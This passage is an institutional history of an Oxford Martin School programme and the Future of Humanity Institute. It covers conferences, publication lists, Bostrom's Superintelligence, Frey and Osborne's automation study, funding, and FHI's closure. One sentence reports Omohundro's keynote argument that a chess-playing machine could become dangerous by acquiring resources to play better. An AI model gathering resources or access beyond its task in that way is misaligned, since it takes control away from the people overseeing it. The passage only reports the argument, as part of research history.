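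Later accounts of the event credit FHI rather than the programme. *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (Müller, 2014), the editorial for the resulting journal issue, mentions only FHI in its credits. Müller and Bostrom ran the academic side of the event, and Ó hÉigeartaigh ran the practical side with help from Dewey and others. Müller held his fellowship through the programme, but he signed the editorial as a member of FHI and the School. Sandberg also names FHI as the host.

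The same few people did the work in every version. "Through its" is probably the most accurate description, because the organisers used it before there was any success to claim, and it fits the way they shared staff and offices. Who paid is less clear. Müller thanks two outside sponsors, a European network for research on cognitive systems and an organisation called Saving Homo Sapiens. But the programme's grant seems to have covered FHI's conferences in general, so it probably helped pay for this one.

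The organisers received 39 submissions and accepted 11. The journal published nine pieces, including one of the two keynote talks. In that talk, Steve Omohundro argued that even a machine built only to win at chess could become dangerous if it began acquiring resources to play better. Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh tested five famous predictions about AI and found them poor, especially the optimistic ones. Müller had doubts about the whole field, and wrote that researchers knew so little about the systems they were discussing that their efforts risked looking "more like theological speculation than like science or analytic philosophy".

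FHI hosted another Oxford conference, on the philosophy and theory of AI, in September 2013, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell as keynote speaker. Sandberg gives Müller much of the credit for the success of these events, so the programme's clearest contribution to them was bringing Müller to Oxford.

### Two publication lists

The Oxford Martin School lists 13 publications on its page for the programme. The Oxford Martin School has 18 entries on its page for FHI, though two of them are versions of the same paper. Three works appear on both pages:

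| Subject | On both pages | Programme's page only | FHI's page only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | *Superintelligence* | The paper on famous AI predictions | The 2015 research priorities document; a paper by Bostrom on AI values |
| Physics and nanotechnology | "Constructor theory" | Drexler's *Radical Abundance* | None |
| Risk | "The Unilateralist's Curse" | "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" | *Global Catastrophic Risks* and two others |
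| Economics and innovation | None | Seven works | None |
| Human enhancement | None | None | Four works |
| Other subjects | None | None | Five works |

Dates and subjects explain some of the division. *Global Catastrophic Risks* and much of the enhancement work came out before the programme existed. The seven economic works, on patents, brands, cities and employment, match Frey's interests.

The School's division of the remaining work between the programme and FHI is hard to explain. Bostrom's paper on existential risk appears only under the programme, although existential risk was FHI's central subject and Sandberg treats the paper as a landmark of FHI's work. Drexler joined FHI in 2011, according to Sandberg, but the School lists his book on nanotechnology under the programme and the video of his lecture about the book under FHI.

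In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US charity, published the research priorities document, a set of guidelines for AI research, after a conference of leading researchers. Dewey drafted it with Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. The Oxford Martin School announced it as the work of a fellow of the programme, but the School's list of publications places it under FHI alone.

The School's staff may have added items to whichever page they were updating. In any case, the lists are incomplete and a poor guide to which grant paid for what. Frey and Osborne's study of automation comes first in the account of selected research on the programme's page, but is missing from the publications listed below it.

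### Did *Superintelligence* make the programme a leader?

On the same page, the Oxford Martin School claims that *Superintelligence* and other work by its members "confirmed the programme as leading the academic field" of AI risk. The book was certainly influential. It is about how to make sure that a machine far more intelligent than people benefits them instead of harming them, which Bostrom calls the control problem. One of its main arguments is that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable system need not have good aims.

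*AI*, a University of Oxford case study for the 2021 national assessment of British university research, reports that *Superintelligence* had sold more than 250,000 copies and been translated into 31 languages. It also reports that the head of Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker, gave the book as one reason for taking the risks of advanced AI seriously, and that the organisation had committed about $115 million to the subject since 2015.

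But the case study credits all this to Bostrom and FHI, and never mentions the programme. This is weaker evidence against the programme's involvement than it seems, because the submission came from the philosophy faculty, which included FHI, and the programme had ended years earlier. Before the book came out, an author's note from Oxford University Press introduced Bostrom as founding director of both FHI and the programme. The School, FHI and the programme also jointly hosted a talk by Bostrom on the book.

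The dates are a bigger problem for the School's claim. Bostrom began what became the book in 2009, a year before the School approved the programme, and an early manuscript was circulating about eight months before the main grant began. The programme therefore can't be credited with the idea, the first draft or FHI's turn towards AI, which was already under way.

The programme arguably helped Bostrom finish *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. Its grant paid his salary for at least part of the period before publication. The programme also brought in Dewey to work on the problem the book addresses. FHI's study group on AGI discussed drafts of the book, and some of these discussions led to separate papers.

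The School has a better claim than the programme, because it funded Bostrom's researchers in one way or another from the first chapter to publication. "Leading the academic field" is a reasonable description if it means that the most influential academic book on AI risk came from this group. However, the group was FHI, and the programme was one of the grants that supported it.

### Frey and Osborne's 47%

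The study of automation was the output least like FHI's usual work. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne examined which existing jobs computers could do and estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. Michael Osborne was a machine learning researcher in Oxford's engineering department.

They started with 702 occupations, picked 70 whose prospects seemed clear, and labelled each by hand as automatable or not. From O\*NET, a US government database of jobs, they took nine measures of how much each occupation requires three things that were hard for machines: handling objects in awkward spaces, creative work, and dealing with people. They trained a statistical model on the 70 labelled occupations to relate these measures to automation. The model gave each occupation a score, *f*, and converted it into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−*f*), so a score of zero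 meant even odds.

Occupations with a probability above 0.7 counted as high risk and made up the 47% of employment. Another 19% was at medium risk and 33% at low risk. To check the model, Frey and Osborne repeatedly trained it on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the other half. It scored nearly 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The test compared the model only with their own labels, so it shows that their judgements were consistent with the job data but not that they were right.

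Sandberg calls the 47% claim "widely cited (and misunderstood)" without explaining the misunderstanding. He probably means people took it as a forecast of job losses. Frey and Osborne estimated what would become technically possible over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They used the mix of jobs in 2010 and didn't try to predict how that mix would change or how many new jobs would appear.

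Even the Oxford Martin School blurred this distinction when it announced a follow-up programme, saying the study had predicted that 47% of US jobs "could be lost to automation within the next 20 years". Some of Frey and Osborne's own wording also sounds like a forecast. They wrote that most transport and logistics workers were "likely to be substituted by computer capital".

Estimates of automation also depend on the unit of analysis. The University of Oxford's *Informing policy by raising awareness of the societal and economic effects*, another case study from 2021, describes later research that examined individual jobs or activities instead of whole occupations. The consultancy McKinsey concluded that machines could fully automate only 5% of occupations, but could take over at least 30% of the activities in about 60% of jobs. Both results can be true, and neither translates directly into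 a number of lost jobs.

### What the programme did for the study

In their acknowledgements, Frey and Osborne thank the programme and the engineering department for hosting a workshop called "Machines and Employment". They also thank 15 people for suggestions, six of whom worked at FHI or in the programme: Armstrong, Bostrom, Dewey, Müller, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Sandberg. According to the university's case study, AI experts informed the 70 hand labels. This may well have happened at the workshop.

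One of the two authors also came from the programme. Frey signed the paper only as a member of the School, but an Oxford Martin School seminar notice describes him as a James Martin Fellow with the programme. Osborne, who supplied the machine learning, was not on its staff. The programme therefore deserves substantial credit for the study, shared with the engineering department.

Other bodies have since put their names to the paper. FHI's website lists it among its own publications. The cover of a later copy names the Oxford Martin Programme on Technology and Employment as publisher, although that programme didn't exist in September 2013. The case study came from the engineering department, so it concentrates on Osborne. It places Frey at the School and leaves out Bostrom's programme.

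### The employment research after 2015

The Programme on Technology and Employment began in January 2015, before Bostrom's grant ran out, as part of a partnership between the School and the bank Citi. Frey and Osborne led the programme, which studied how technology changes companies and industries, why some places adapt better than others, and how this affects living standards and inequality. The School later renamed it the Programme on the Future of Work.

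This is the clearest case of the School's "kickstarter" policy working as intended. A short grant helped to produce a prominent result, and an outside funder then supported a separate programme on the subject. The Oxford Martin School (2019) traces the Future of Work programme to the 2013 study. Frey still directs the programme. Its recent publications, listed in the Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Future of Work*, include research on how AI is affecting translators and the demand for language skills.

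### The AI research and the end of FHI

The AI work stayed at FHI and found larger funders. When FLI published the research priorities in January 2015, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who had publicly recommended *Superintelligence*, announced $10 million for research on AI's safety and future effects. FLI awarded $1.8 million to FHI's researchers, and the largest known award went to Bostrom. *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016) reports that he received $1.5 million for a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre on AI policy. FHI's Governance of AI Program, which studied the politics of advanced AI, grew out of that centre.

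The European Research Council gave €2 million for a project on making decisions under radical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy then became FHI's most important backer, giving £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The two grants together were more than twelve times what the School had spent on the programme. They came with few restrictions, so FHI's researchers no longer had to take on work like the insurance project to pay for their other work. The institute reached about 40 staff just before the pandemic.

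The money did not protect FHI, and Sandberg blames the Faculty of Philosophy, which had limited capacity to process appointments and froze both hiring and fundraising in 2020. FHI never spent a large part of the 2018 grant. Sandberg recalls that it once took 308 emails to get a small grant paid into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. The AI governance group, by then FHI's largest team, left the university in 2021 and became an independent organisation.

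Other researchers left during the freeze, and FHI closed in April 2024 after the faculty declined to renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg's account gives FHI's side of the dispute, but he accepts some of the blame. He writes that FHI did too little to maintain good relations with the faculty and several times misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages.

### What the School supports now

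The School has since returned to both of the programme's main interests, AI and technological forecasting. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative works on regulation, technical oversight and international standards for the most advanced AI. Osborne and Robert Trager, a specialist in international relations, direct it. It also lists Toby Ord, formerly of FHI, as a senior researcher. In early 2026 the initiative held a meeting in New Delhi ahead of an international summit on AI.

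FHI's last major funder now also supports this work. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025) records a grant of £4.25 million over four years, recommended by Open Philanthropy, for a programme on technical AI governance. The grant is about three and a half times the School's grant for Bostrom's programme.

A separate Programme on Forecasting Technological Change does the forecasting work. The Oxford Martin School's *Which technologies will shape our future?* (2026) lists that programme's central questions: which technologies are likely to advance, how quickly people will adopt them, and which might develop so fast that they endanger humanity. Bostrom's programme started with much the same questions in 2010.
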